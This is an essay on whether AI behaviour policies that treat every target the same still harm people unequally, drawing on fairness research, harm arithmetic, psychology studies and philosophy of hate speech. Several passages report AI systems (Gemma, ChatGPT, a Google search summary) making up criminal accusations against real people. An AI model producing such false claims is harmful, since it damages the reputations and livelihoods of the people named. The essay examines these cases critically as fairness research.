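# When the same AI behaviour harms people unequally: power, symmetry and fairness

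## What it means for a model to treat everyone the same

Users ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write about other people, for example in jokes about politicians, reference letters for former colleagues or angry posts about a landlord. The company that builds the model has to decide how the model responds to such requests. The obvious rule is to give the same response to the same request, whoever the text is about. People who think about fairness disagree over whether this rule is fair, because the same text can briefly embarrass one person and lead another to lose their job.

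Suppose a user asks a model to write a post saying that X steals from work, and offers no evidence. X might be a senator, a shop assistant, or a shop assistant from an ethnic group that many people in town already think of as thieves. If the model writes all three posts, identical except for the name, it has in one sense treated the three people the same. The senator's press office will probably deal with the post within hours. The shop assistant's manager may not wait for a denial, and if the assistant belongs to the stereotyped group, the manager may see the post as confirming what he already believed.

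### User, target and audience

This example involves the user who asks for the text, the person or group it targets, and the audience who reads it. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, make much the same distinction for jokes between the target, who is the subject of the joke, and the listener, who hears it and may also be the target. The user can be the target too. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a short, balding computer science professor who asks to be roasted, and wants the model to oblige. The professor has agreed to the joke, unlike the shop assistant, who isn't in the conversation.

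In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied fairness towards users by testing whether ChatGPT responds differently to the same prompt when the user's name changes. They call this "first-person" fairness and contrast it with "third-person" fairness, towards people whom AI systems rank for loans, prison sentences or jobs. Both kinds apply in an example from one of their footnotes, where Lakisha asks for help with a reference letter for Emily, who wants a job at Harvard. Lakisha is the user, Emily is the target and Harvard is the audience. A chatbot could serve Lakisha as well as it serves anybody and still write a worse letter for Emily than it would have written for Greg. The problem of equal rules and unequal harm is about people in Emily's position.

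### What counts as the same response

A behaviour policy is the rule, written or learned, that determines how a model responds to each kind of request. Written policies are fairly new. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI developers around the world have begun to publish "model specs", which set out how their models are intended to behave. A learned policy is what the model actually does after training, and it can differ from the written one. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 written statements of intended behaviour and found gaps of up to 20%. A model may therefore treat people unequally even if its spec calls for equal treatment.

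The opposite mismatch can also occur. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models often treat groups equally as a shortcut when a good answer would distinguish between them. They had models decide whether group membership mattered before answering the question. This two-step method gave the best score for recognising relevant differences in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. If they are right about the cause, some of the equal treatment in today's models is unintended.

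A symmetric policy is a behaviour policy whose response stays the same when one target replaces another and nothing else changes. In notation, let *r* be a request with a gap where the target goes, so that *r*(*a*) is the request about *a*, and let π be the policy. Then π is symmetric between *a* and *b* for the request *r* if

π(*r*(*a*)) = π(*r*(*b*)),

ignoring the name itself where it turns up in the text. This is close to the standard that Kim and colleagues adopt, counterfactual fairness, on which changing only a sensitive attribute such as race should leave a model's output alone. The definition here is broader, since it also covers changes that nobody would call sensitive, such as putting a senator in place of a shop assistant.

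Chatbots are random, so they can give different replies to the same prompt with the same name attached, as Eloundou and colleagues point out. π(*r*(*a*)) therefore has to stand for a distribution over possible replies, and symmetry means that each reply is as likely for *a* as the matching reply is for *b*. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model scores a proof of the Pythagorean theorem 5 out of 5 when the student is Mike. If it gives the identical proof 4.5 when the student is Maria, OpenAI counts that as a violation. But a single pair of scores could differ by chance, so a swap test, which changes only the identity in a prompt and checks whether the response changes, has to repeat the comparison many times.

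A test of equal treatment also has to change one thing at a time. The main measure in Kim and colleagues' experiment compares how often a model refuses to write a joke told by A about B with how often it refuses one told by B about A. This changes both the speaker and the target, so a gap could come from how the model treats the speaker, the target, or the pairing. They also ran 13,200 requests with a target and no speaker (80 templates, 33 identities, five models), which isolate the effect of the target.

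Symmetry is a weak requirement. A model that writes all three theft posts meets it, as does one that refuses all three or one that flips a coin each time to decide.

### Why equal outputs don't give equal harms

The harm a text does depends on both the text and the person it is about. Let *h*(*y*, *t*) be the harm that a text *y* does to a target *t*, leaving aside for now that harm also depends on the audience. Symmetry is a condition on *y* alone, so it doesn't guarantee that *h*(*y*, *a*) equals *h*(*y*, *b*). These usually differ, because people differ in who will believe the text about them and in what they stand to lose.

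Suppose, with invented numbers, that the theft post does 1 unit of harm to the senator, 10 to the shop assistant, and 15 to the shop assistant from the stereotyped group. A model that flips a coin to decide whether to write the post halves the average harm to each target, to 0.5, 5 and 7.5, but the proportions stay the same. If the model writes the post with the same probability *p* for everyone, the expected harm to each target is *p* times *h*, so the ratio between any two targets is the same for every *p* above zero. When *p* is zero, the model refuses everybody. To equalise the harm while still writing some posts, the model would have to give up symmetry, for example by writing the senator's post every time, the shop assistant's one time in ten, and the other shop assistant's one time in fifteen. With harms like these, a developer who wants equal outputs and equal harms has to make the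 model refuse all three requests.

Research on fairness in machine learning also treats harm as depending on the target. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) includes test questions in which assuming that a Muslim is a terrorist counts as more harmful than assuming that an atheist is one. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) distinguishes treatment that harms any group, such as a disparity in hiring, from treatment that may harm only certain groups. If that is right, harm can't be measured from the text alone.

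### Symmetry depends on how you describe the rule

A developer might write the rule "never insult anyone for their race" or the rule "never insult a minority". A model can apply either one without exception, but only the first gives the same answer when the target's race changes. Suppose a user in a mostly white country asks for a racial insult about a Black man and then for one about a white man. Under "never insult anyone for their race", the model refuses both requests. Under "never insult a minority", it refuses the first, but the rule gives it no reason to refuse the second.

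Uniform application is therefore cheap. Any rule has it, including "refuse insults about senators and nobody else", provided the model sticks to it. Symmetry is harder to get, and a policy has it only with respect to particular swaps:

| Rule | Swap a white man for a Black man, same job | Swap a senator for a shop assistant, same race |
|---|---|---|
| Never insult anyone for their race | Same response | Same response |
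| Never insult a minority | Response changes | Same response |
| Never accuse a private person of a crime without evidence | Same response | Response changes |
| Never accuse anyone of a crime without evidence | Same response | Same response |

OpenAI's October 2025 spec has this structure. It forbids hateful content about protected groups, meaning groups defined by a trait such as race, religion, sex or disability that a law or a company's rules single out for protection. The rule covers majorities too. The model should decline to put "no white people" in an advertisement for a roommate, and should refuse to list reasons for putting Christians in camps. Within race and within religion, the rule looks symmetric. But the model should write the same advertisement with "no parents" in it. Whether that is unequal treatment depends on whether parents and white people are alike in the way that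 matters, which OpenAI decided before anyone ran a test, when it chose which traits to protect.

Whether the correct answer looks symmetric also depends on what you hold fixed. *AI's Fairness Problem* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that Google's Gemini wrongly advised that the law requires a synagogue to treat Catholic and Jewish applicants for the post of rabbi the same. If only the applicant's religion changes, the correct answer changes too, so it looks asymmetric. If the institution's religion changes as well, so that a Catholic parish is looking for a Catholic priest, the same law applies and the asymmetry disappears.

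The rule "write the post only if the expected harm to the target is below a certain level" mentions no race, office or income, and it gives everyone's losses the same weight. Yet a model following it would write the post about the senator and refuse to write one about either shop assistant. Rules like this may become more common in practice, because OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the replacement for the 2025 text on 29 October 2026, includes harm minimization among the five values that now organise the company's guidance. Someone who defends identical outputs and someone who defends the harm threshold can both accurately claim to treat everyone by the same rule.

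In his 1982 article *The Empty Idea of Equality*, the legal scholar Peter Westen argued that "treat likes alike" has no content until we use some outside value to decide which people and which treatments are alike. Once we have that value, he argued, the principle of equality adds nothing. He concluded that people should give up the language of equality altogether.

The argument that equal treatment depends on outside values seems right, but the advice to drop the language of equal treatment seems too strong. When a model gives Mike a 5 and Maria a 4.5 for the same proof, the mismatch is a good reason to look for a justification, and in that case there is none. The mismatch can't settle harder cases, where someone offers a justification and the dispute is over whether it is any good.

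### Office, money and group standing

The justification offered in the theft example is that the senator has more social power. Social power is a person's or group's ability to influence others, answer back and absorb losses, and it comes in at least three kinds. Office or fame gives a person a platform, so a denial reaches about as many people as the accusation did. Money pays for a lawyer or covers living expenses during six months without wages. Group standing affects what the audience is already inclined to believe.

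A person can be high on one of these and low on another. The senator may belong to the group that people stereotype as thieves, and somebody whose clumsy video went viral last week may have fame and nothing else. For the same reason, it makes sense that Kim and colleagues keep wealth, profession and race as separate categories among the ten in their experiment.

Groups also can't be ranked on a single scale of power. *Identities are not Interchangeable* contrasts sexism, under which men and women still live closely together, with racism, under which people of different races often live apart. It also cites earlier work finding that the wording of hateful language depended more on the kind of identity attacked than on whether the target's group was dominant or marginalised. Describing a group only as "less powerful" may therefore be too coarse to predict the effects of a given text.

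This makes a rule like "be more careful about people with less power" hard to apply. If power means holding office, the model should write the post about the senator from the stereotyped group, but if it means her group's standing, the model should refuse. The answer should probably depend on what the post says. Her office protects her considerably against a complaint about her voting record, but less against a story about theft that draws on a stereotype about her group, and her savings offer little protection against a racial slur.

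### Harm, unequal harm and wrong

Someone who objects to the model that writes all three posts could mean several different things.

They could mean that the policy does harm, regardless of how it affects anyone else. The shop assistant loses her job, and that would be just as bad if she were the only person anyone ever asked a chatbot about.

They could mean that the policy spreads harm unequally. This complaint requires at least two people, and, oddly, making the senator worse off would partly address it. It also separates formal equality, the view that fairness means applying the same rule to everyone, from substantive equality, the view that fairness also depends on what the rule does to people in their actual circumstances.

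Or they could mean that the policy wrongs someone, who then has a claim against whoever wrote the post or set the rule. How much an act harms someone is a poor guide to whether it wrongs them. A made-up accusation of theft plausibly wrongs the senator even if nobody believes it and she loses nothing. If the shop assistant really has been stealing from the till and the user has the footage, an accurate report to the manager may harm her far more than any post would harm the senator, but it is hard to see how the report wrongs her.

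Treating these complaints as one makes the case against symmetric policies look easier to make than it is. Evidence that the posts seriously harm shop assistants is a reason to write fewer of them, but a developer can act on it symmetrically by refusing all three requests. To show that the symmetry itself is at fault, a critic has to explain why losing more than the senator gives the shop assistant a complaint that she wouldn't have had if the senator had suffered just as much.

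## Why the same output can harm one person more than another

The shop assistant loses more than the senator, although far fewer people will see the post about her. How much harm a text does depends on how many people see it, how readily they believe it and what they can do to the target. It also depends on whether the target can answer, how well she can withstand a loss, and how many similar injuries came before. A text about a senator usually reaches more people, but the senator is usually better off than a shop assistant on most of the other factors.

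### Readers, believers and the employer

In a hypothetical case, a false theft claim about the senator reaches 100,000 people, and 2% believe it. The same claim about the shop assistant reaches 200 people, and 40% believe it. That means 2,000 people believe the claim about the senator and 80 believe the one about the shop assistant, but one of the 80 is her employer, and she loses her job.

If you only count believers, the senator does 25 times worse. To get the opposite answer you have to count what each believer can do. Suppose reader *i* believes the text with probability *b*ᵢ and can then cost the target *c*ᵢ. The expected harm is the sum over all the readers:

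*H* = Σ *b*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

Suppose an ordinary believer does either woman 1 unit of harm, by voting for somebody else or being unfriendly in the street, and the employer can do the assistant 5,000 units of harm by firing her. The senator's total is 2,000, and the assistant's is 79 + 5,000 = 5,079. If the assistant could easily find another job, so that losing this one did her only 1,000 units of harm, her total would be 1,079 and the senator would be worse off. The two totals would be equal if losing the job did her 1,921 units of harm.

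This calculation assumes that the employer believes the post, which a developer writing a rule can't know in advance. If the employer has the same 40% chance of believing it as everyone else, the assistant's expected harm is 0.4 × (199 + 5,000), or about 2,080, barely more than the senator's 2,000. So wider reach can nearly offset greater severity. The two women still face very different risks, because the senator is almost sure of a small loss spread over many people, while the assistant has a 40% chance of losing her living.

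Stereotypes affect the belief term. Suppose people post accusations like this three times as often when they are true as when they are false. By Bayes' rule for updating on evidence, a reader who starts out thinking that 5% of shop assistants steal should put the chance that the accusation is true at about 14%. A reader who starts out thinking that 25% of people from the assistant's ethnic group steal should put it at 50%, even though both readers treat the post as equally strong evidence. An employer who fires people once theft looks as likely as not would therefore fire an assistant judged by the second estimate and keep one judged by the first.

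A false AI output can sometimes harm a person even if only one reader acts on it. Ashley MacIsaac, an award-winning Canadian fiddler, is suing Google over an AI-generated search summary that, according to his lawsuit, falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. CKOM, a Canadian radio station, reported in May 2026 that a First Nation near Halifax confronted him with the summary and cancelled his concert. His fame didn't help him with the people who controlled that booking. No court has tested his claims yet.

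The reader with power can also be an institution. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes disparities in a model's outputs from the harms that appear when organisations use those outputs. Speech recognition makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A mistake in a voice memo is a nuisance, but a mistake in a court's official transcript could affect the judgment.

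### Answering the claim

Someone who can reply to a false claim may be able to reduce the number of people who believe it. On a Friday in October 2025, US senator Marsha Blackburn said that Google's Gemma model had made up a sexual assault allegation against her, with links to fake news articles. Nusca (2025) reported in *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* that by Monday Google no longer offered the model in AI Studio, its site for developers.

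Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, had a harder time. According to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*, ChatGPT falsely told him that he had murdered two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. He complained to the Norwegian data protection authority with help from the digital rights group noyb. In its statement *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb accused OpenAI of offering people no way to correct false information about them. In the complaint, which Fortune (2025) quotes, Holmen worried about the story leaking in his home town. That audience would be tiny for a senator, but it includes most of the people he lives among.

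These two cases illustrate why courts pay attention to a target's ability to reply. They can't show how much of the difference came from Blackburn's political office, because they involve different companies and products. Google said it had never meant Gemma for consumers or factual questions, which may have made it easier to withdraw.

A reply also has to arrive in time. The First Nation apologised publicly to MacIsaac only after it had cancelled the concert. A denial can also spread the accusation. When a senator denies a story that 100,000 people have read, most of her audience has probably heard it already, but if the shop assistant posts "I am not a thief" to everyone she knows, many of them will be hearing of the accusation for the first time. In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, Holmen worried that some people think there is "no smoke without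 fire".

### Savings and earlier injuries

The same loss also hurts more when you have less. Economists often model this with a logarithm, so that the effect of a loss depends on the share of a person's money it takes. Suppose a false claim costs each woman $2,000. If the senator has $200,000 in savings, her loss on this scale is ln(200,000/198,000), or about 0.01. If the assistant has $2,500, hers is ln(2,500/500), or about 1.6, which is about 160 times as large. The exact ratio depends on the choice of curve, and no smooth curve captures thresholds such as no longer having enough money to pay the rent.

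Earlier injuries can make a later one worse in at least two ways. They may have used up the person's protection against it, as when an employer forgives a first complaint but acts on a second. They may also change how a remark feels, because someone who has heard the same thing from a teacher, a landlord and a policeman can't easily dismiss it as one person's opinion.

It isn't obvious that an insult always does more harm to the less powerful person. Senators receive a great deal of abuse, probably more than most shop assistants. But much of it comes with the job, and a senator can have her staff handle her inbox. A member of a stereotyped group may face the same insult at work, in shops and at her children's school.

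### What psychologists have measured

The harms in the calculation above came from other people's actions, but a text can also hurt directly by making the target or others in the same group feel worse. The largest body of evidence on this is about discrimination in general, not AI-written text.

*The consequences of perceived discrimination for psychological well-being* (Schmitt and colleagues, 2014) combined 328 estimates, covering 144,246 people, of the correlation between perceived discrimination and well-being, including self-esteem, depression, anxiety and life satisfaction. The correlation was −.24 in disadvantaged groups and −.10 in advantaged ones. Squaring these figures shows that perceived discrimination is associated with about 6% of the variation in well-being in disadvantaged groups and 1% in advantaged ones.

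It is tempting to conclude that the same treatment hurts disadvantaged people more than twice as much. Correlations can't show that, for several reasons.

Causation might run the other way, since people who are already depressed may notice or remember more slights. Schmitt and colleagues partly addressed this with studies that followed people over time and controlled for their earlier well-being. The correlation persisted in those studies but was smaller, at −.15. A later review, *Understanding how discrimination can affect health*, also describes weaker links in longitudinal studies and in representative samples.

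Perceived discrimination also tends to come with real discrimination. If a landlord turns a woman away because of her race, she is unhappy about the prejudice and also has nowhere to live, and a survey can't easily separate the two harms.

The gap between the groups could also arise because discrimination varies less in one group than in the other. A correlation equals the effect of each extra unit of discrimination multiplied by how much discrimination varies within the group, divided by how much well-being varies. If advantaged people mostly report little discrimination, their experiences vary less and the correlation shrinks, even if each incident hurts them just as much. If well-being varies equally in both groups, discrimination would need to vary only about 40% as much among advantaged people to turn −.24 into −.10.

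Experiments avoid most of these problems because researchers randomly assign what people experience. Schmitt and colleagues also combined 54 experimental estimates from 2,640 people. Leading people to believe that discrimination against them was widespread lowered their well-being by a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = −.25), but leading people to blame one bad event on discrimination instead of on themselves had no detectable effect (*d* = .06).

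Emmer, Dorn and Mata (2024), in *The Immediate Effect of Discrimination on Mental Health*, updated this with 73 randomised studies and 12,097 participants. They included more kinds of single event, such as unfair treatment by an experimenter or reading about an incident against one's own group. Their results were:

| Comparison | Effect on mental health, in standard deviations | Test of the difference |
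|---|---|---|
| Marginalised groups | −0.34 | *p* = .060 |
| Non-marginalised groups | −0.16 | |
| Discrimination presented as pervasive | −0.55 | *p* = .032 |
| A single event | −0.25 | |

The first comparison comes closest in this literature to testing whether equal treatment does unequal harm. The difference was in the expected direction but didn't reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Emmer and colleagues added this hypothesis while revising the paper and hadn't preregistered it. They also grouped samples of mixed status with the non-marginalised ones. The treatment wasn't really equal either, since some non-marginalised participants were treated unfairly over things like their choice of university subject, which is hard to compare with racism.

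The second comparison somewhat supports the idea that repetition matters. But the "pervasive" studies mostly told people how common discrimination against their group was, so they don't show that the fiftieth identical insult hurts more than the first. All of the experiments measured feelings straight afterwards, in convenience samples made up mostly of young, educated women. Emmer and colleagues think this probably makes their estimates too low, given that experimenters can't ethically reproduce the worst of what people go through.

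### Which errors hurt women and men

Experiments on software errors are closer to the case of an AI model, and they show that the direction of the harm can depend on the content of the error. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, used a photo search that reports objects that aren't in the picture. Reporting an oven in a photo of a woman reinforces a stereotype, reporting one in a photo of a man violates it, and reporting a bowl in a photo of a woman does neither.

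In an initial survey, 80 people judged which of 80 common objects were stereotypes of men or women. More than half of them agreed on only 13 objects, including handbags and trucks. Nobody picked keyboards, although earlier research on bias had treated them as a stereotype of men.

A hundred participants then rated how personally harmful they found each kind of error, on a scale from 0 to 9. Women rated the stereotype-reinforcing errors 1.06 points more harmful than the neutral ones. For men the difference was 0.18, which could easily be chance. In a second experiment, with 300 people and a larger set of objects, the differences were 0.67 for women and 0.33 for men, both statistically significant. So stereotype-reinforcing errors seem to bother women more than men. Emmer and colleagues found no overall difference between women and men in how much discrimination hurt, so the gap probably has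 more to do with these particular stereotypes than with women being more sensitive in general.

The second experiment also found that men rated stereotype-violating errors as more harmful than stereotype-reinforcing ones, by 0.34 points, while women rated the reinforcing errors as more harmful, by 0.25 points. The strongest reactions were to errors about things people wear, such as when the software wrongly detected lipstick on a man. Wang and colleagues suggest that some men felt their masculinity was threatened, or that the ratings partly reflect transphobia. They argue that designers should give such complaints less weight.

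That may be right, but a developer who discounts some people's reported distress because of where it comes from can no longer decide what the model should do from the amount of distress alone. The developer also has to decide which distress counts.

Wang and colleagues also looked for effects on the audience. They showed each of 600 people one of the three kinds of error, chosen at random, then measured their beliefs and attitudes about women and men, and how they labelled photos. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant differences. They suspect that such effects build up too slowly to detect in a single session. In any case, people's reactions to a few errors about ovens are weak evidence of how an employer would react to reading that a named employee steals.

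### When one model answers everybody

A widely used model shows much the same tendencies across millions of conversations, whereas people who write nasty posts each have different grudges.

Philosophers have explained why it matters if many employers use the same hiring software. If one employer rejects applicants for a silly reason, they can apply elsewhere, and arguably the employer hasn't wronged them. But if most employers use the same software, they can all reject the same people for the same silly reason. This can happen even when the software is equally accurate for every race and sex, because its mistakes can repeatedly affect the same individuals. Switching to a rival product may not help much if its developer trained it on the same data.

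Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. Good applicants who apply to all ten will average one wrongful rejection each, whether the employers' mistakes are independent or come from one shared tool. But the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is one in ten billion if the mistakes are independent, and one in ten if the employers share a tool.

Repeated errors can do less harm than scattered ones. Suppose ten people who matter to the shop assistant each ask a chatbot about her, and each answer has a 10% chance of including a false theft claim. If the answers vary independently, the chance that at least one of the ten reads the claim is 65%. If everyone gets the same answer, it is 10%. Identical answers are therefore safer for someone whom a single bad report could ruin, but riskier for someone looking for work, who needs only one employer to think well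 of her. Real chatbots fall between these two cases, since their answers vary but tend to be similar.

A shared mistake is also easier to fix, because one correction covers every later conversation, while ten gossips must each be corrected separately. But getting the company to make that correction is difficult. MacIsaac says in his lawsuit that Google neither contacted him nor apologised, and he told a reporter that he didn't know how long the label would follow him.

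A symmetric policy can also produce unequal harm at scale, because it fixes the response to each request but not how many requests users make. Suppose 9,000 users ask for jokes about one ethnic group stealing and 1,000 ask for the same jokes about another. A model that fulfils half of the requests about each group will write 4,500 jokes about the first and 500 about the second, so the first group gets nine times as much of whatever effect the jokes have on a group's public standing. A swap test would miss this because it compares the responses to two requests that differ only in the group named, without measuring how often users make each request.

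### Predicting the harm to one person

Developers cannot use these findings to predict with much confidence how a particular person will react. Emmer and colleagues found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between marginalised and non-marginalised groups. If the groups started out equal and scores follow a bell curve, this means that when one random person from each group faces discrimination in the laboratory, the marginalised person will feel worse afterwards about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

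Some results don't follow group power. *Intersecting identities, different struggles*, which surveyed more than 1,500 college students in Texas, found that the link between stigma-related discrimination and depression was strongest among women of colour (a slope of .54), followed by white men (.47), white women (.40) and men of colour (.28), although the estimate for white men was the least precise. Experiences also vary a lot within each group. *Rise of the alt‐White?* found that most men in a nationwide sample of white men did not feel discriminated against, but one subgroup had high psychological distress and low financial security. A rule based only on race and sex would treat these men the same as the majority.

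People also interpret the same remark differently. *Do Members of Disadvantaged Groups Explain Group Status With Group Stereotypes?* describes the rejection-identification model, which holds that members of a disadvantaged group can protect their self-esteem by attributing bad treatment to prejudice, especially when they see it as illegitimate. Someone who thinks "he said that because he's a bigot" may get over the remark sooner than someone who wonders whether it was true. This would fit Schmitt and colleagues' finding that blaming a single event on discrimination did no measurable damage.

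A target's circumstances are probably easier to predict than her feelings. A developer can't tell whether an insult would upset a shop assistant, but can be fairly sure that she has no press office and that her employer could fire her.

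## Insults and jokes about groups with more or less power

An insult or a joke can do damage without making any claim that someone could believe or deny, whereas a false accusation does most of its damage by changing what people believe about the target. In *Public Response to Racist Speech* (1989), the legal scholar Mari Matsuda describes a Black family in a coffee shop in a small Texas town. A white man puts a card on their table with the message that the Ku Klux Klan has just paid them a visit, and they leave. The card contains no insult or explicit threat. A white family who got the same card might be puzzled or disgusted, but they would probably stay.

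If the same words can have such different effects, perhaps a rule about insults should consider who is being insulted. In comedy, a version of this idea is that comedians should "punch up" at people with more power than themselves and shouldn't "punch down" at people with less. A chatbot has no social position of its own, so a developer who adopted this rule would have to compare the target's power with that of the user or the rest of society.

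### Matsuda's rule and Waldron's reason

Richard Delgado had earlier proposed letting victims of racist insults sue. *Public Response to Racist Speech* goes further and recommends criminal and administrative penalties, but only for speech that conveys a message of racial inferiority, targets a historically oppressed group, and is persecutory, hateful and degrading.

The condition about the target makes the rule asymmetric. The state could punish a white speaker for calling Black people subhuman, but not a Black speaker for calling white people devils. Matsuda accepts that the second remark may hurt, but she thinks the difference in power between the groups makes the hurt so much smaller that the law should not punish the remark. Legislators have mostly not followed her. Canada's criminal code, for example, penalises wilfully promoting hatred on grounds such as race or religion, whichever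 race or religion is targeted, and the laws in France, the UK and Australia are similar in this respect.

In his 2009 lectures *Dignity and Defamation*, Waldron describes the harm of hate speech in a way that could support either kind of law. He thinks hate speech attacks people's dignity, meaning "one's status as a member of society in good standing" (quoted in *The Harm in Hate Speech*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). In a decent society, people can go about their business assuming that others will treat them as equals. Waldron calls this assurance a public good, and a fragile one, because everyone has to help provide it.

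In one of Matsuda's cases, a Japanese-American professor arrives in an Australian city and sees posters on telephone poles telling Asians to get out or face a race war. She takes care to sound educated when she talks to shop assistants and cab drivers, and when somebody overcharges her, she decides not to complain.

Everyone needs this assurance, so Waldron's account doesn't require a list of oppressed groups. But posters telling white people to leave the same city would probably have done less to undermine it, because a white resident had plenty of other evidence that the police, landlords and shopkeepers would treat her properly. Eurozine's *The harm of hate speech*, which defends such laws, gives special weight to communities with histories of injustice. A judge could therefore apply the same test to everybody and still rule in favour of some groups more often than others.

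The weak point in this argument is causation. To justify a ban on these grounds, its supporters have to show that hate speech erodes people's standing and that a ban would protect it. The posters might have reflected hostility that the professor would have faced without them.

### How an insult could rank people

Some philosophers make a stronger claim, which doesn't depend on what the insult later causes. When a priest says "I pronounce you husband and wife", he is marrying the couple, not describing a marriage or persuading anyone of anything. If a guest says the same words, the couple isn't married, because the guest lacks the authority.

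The philosopher Rae Langton applies this to degrading speech. Suppose a minister in apartheid South Africa announces that Black people may not vote. The announcement ranks them below white people and makes it legitimate to turn them away from the polling station, so it seems to be part of the inequality as well as a cause of it. Her argument about hate speech runs roughly as follows:

1. Some utterances change people's standing, or change what others may do to them.
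2. An utterance can do this only if the speaker has the relevant authority.
3. Ranking a racial group as inferior, and so permitting discrimination against it, is a change of this kind.
4. Racist speech can therefore subordinate people, provided the speaker has authority.

However, most racist speech comes from people who hold no office. Ishani Maitra gives the example of an Arab woman on a crowded subway car. An older white man calls her a terrorist and tells her to go home, loudly enough for everyone to hear, and nobody intervenes. He is obviously doing something bad to her, but he has no official authority, and the other passengers may not even respect him.

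In *The Authority of Hate Speech*, Langton replies that people can acquire authority informally. She distinguishes epistemic authority (having your word believed) from practical authority (being able to tell people what to do). If somebody starts handing out tasks at a meeting as if he were in charge, and the others go along with it, he more or less is in charge. Maitra thinks silence can be enough. By not objecting, the passengers give the man authority within the subway car, even if they hate what he is saying.

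This seems to make authority too easy to get. The passengers may be afraid of him, or may not realize that silence looks like agreement. A stricter version of Maitra's view would treat their silence as giving him authority only if they understood how it would look and could have spoken up safely.

Mary Kate McGowan argues that the man doesn't need authority, because ordinary conversation constantly changes what is acceptable. If Ann tells Greg she is pleased about Paul's promotion, Greg will find it harder to criticize Paul, even though Ann has no power over Greg. A racist remark can likewise make further racist remarks more acceptable, and the way people already treat the group elsewhere adds to its effect. *Solving the Authority Problem* (2023) builds on McGowan's work but reintroduces authority in a weaker, "deflated" form.

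Only some of these replies support an asymmetric rule. Imagine that a Black man on the subway calls a white woman a devil and a snake, and again nobody objects. If silence gives a speaker authority, he has as much as the white man in Maitra's example. A speaker can also have local authority without high national status. Louis Farrakhan, who called white people devils in sermons in the 1980s, had little standing with most Americans but a great deal within the Nation of Islam, an organisation with some 50,000 members.

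McGowan's appeal to wider social practices produces an asymmetry. "Terrorist" connects with how some employers, airport staff and strangers already treat Arabs, while "white devil" connects with far fewer such practices. But the argument works better for humiliation and discrimination than for violence. A follower with a motive and a weapon can attack somebody whose group has no history of being discriminated against. A long history of mistreatment may even make members of an oppressed group readier to act on a call for revenge. So the case for an asymmetric rule is decent for degrading speech but much weaker for encouraging violence.

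In *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, Langton (2026) distinguishes two ways to answer harmful speech, which are to contradict it or to undermine the power that makes it harmful. If someone calls a woman a terrorist, a passenger could contradict the speaker by saying "she isn't a terrorist", or challenge the speaker's power by asking "who put you in charge?" Langton acknowledges that her argument does not yet explain the social rules that give people such powers.

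### Whether a chatbot has authority

A chatbot has no race or social rank, so it can't speak as a member of a dominant group. It can still have epistemic authority in Langton's sense, which requires only that users believe what it tells them. If a user asks whether Roma people are less honest than others and the chatbot answers yes, the user may trust the answer much as he would trust an expert's. The First Nation that cancelled Ashley MacIsaac's concert seems to have trusted a search summary in this way.

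When a user instead asks for an insult to post, the chatbot isn't vouching for it. Readers see the user's name on the post, so any authority the insult has for them comes from the user. The same sentence about Roma people could therefore do more harm as an answer to a question than as a line in a comic sketch, and a test that compared only the words would not detect the difference.

A chatbot can also resemble the silent passengers. Suppose a user types a racist rant and asks for help making it funnier. If Maitra is right, going along with the user might license the rant, but in a private chat there is nobody else for the user to have authority over. McGowan's account fits the case better, because a conversation can shift what the user thinks is acceptable without anyone having authority. Philosophers developed these theories for conversations between people, and experiments are needed to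 show whether users take a chatbot's help as approval.

### Slurs, reclaimed slurs, bankers and cleaners

A slur gets much of its force from how people have used it before. White Americans used the n-word while denying Black people jobs, votes and physical safety, and anyone who hears it now knows that. "Honky", a slur for white people, has no such history, and English speakers use it far less, so a white target is less likely to have heard it recently. The argument from history seems stronger than the one from repetition, for which the evidence is thin.

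This gives a developer little reason to treat the two words differently. Few users have a good use for either as an insult, so they lose almost nothing if a model refuses to write both that way. An exception for quoting a slur, as in a history essay, can also cover both words.

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur used against them, as many gay people have done with "queer". The word and the target stay the same, but the speaker changes. Thai, Borgella and Sanchez studied how the speaker's group affects reactions to disparaging jokes. In one study, participants saw a straight or a gay person make a joke disparaging gay people. In another, a white, Black or Asian person made one about Asian people. In a third, participants judged how acceptable such jokes were from members of various groups. In all three, participants responded better to a disparaging joke when it came from a member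 of the group it disparaged.

A chatbot doesn't belong to any of the groups it is asked to joke about, but its user may. If a developer has the chatbot accept what users say about their identity, anybody can lie, but if it ignores what they say, a gay comedian can't get help with material that he could perform without trouble. Looking at the purpose of the request may be more practical, since a script for a drag night and a message to a frightened classmate are usually easy to tell apart.

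Jokes about bankers and cleaners involve power but not race or religion. A joke about greedy bankers is partly a complaint about what they do with other people's money, while a joke about stupid cleaners suggests that they deserve their low wages. But the target's power only partly determines whether a joke is cruel. It is cruel to joke about a banker who killed himself after a financial crash, and a joke about a cleaner's long struggle with the office microwave could easily be affectionate.

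Audiences seem to notice whether a joke targets someone with more or less power than the joker. Betz and DiDonato (2024), in *Downward-punching disparagement humor harms interpersonal impressions and trust*, tested a sexist joke on 161 people and a joke between a boss and an employee on 331. In both studies, people who punched down came across as less competent, lower in status and less trustworthy than people who punched up. This is evidence of harm to the joker's image, not direct evidence about the target. A user who asks a chatbot for a joke about the new intern might still want to know that telling it could make them look worse.

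A joke can do more harm than plain criticism. The Psychologist reports experiments by Jazaieri and Rucker in which satirical memes damaged a target's reputation more than direct criticism did, possibly because satire makes people think of the target as less human.

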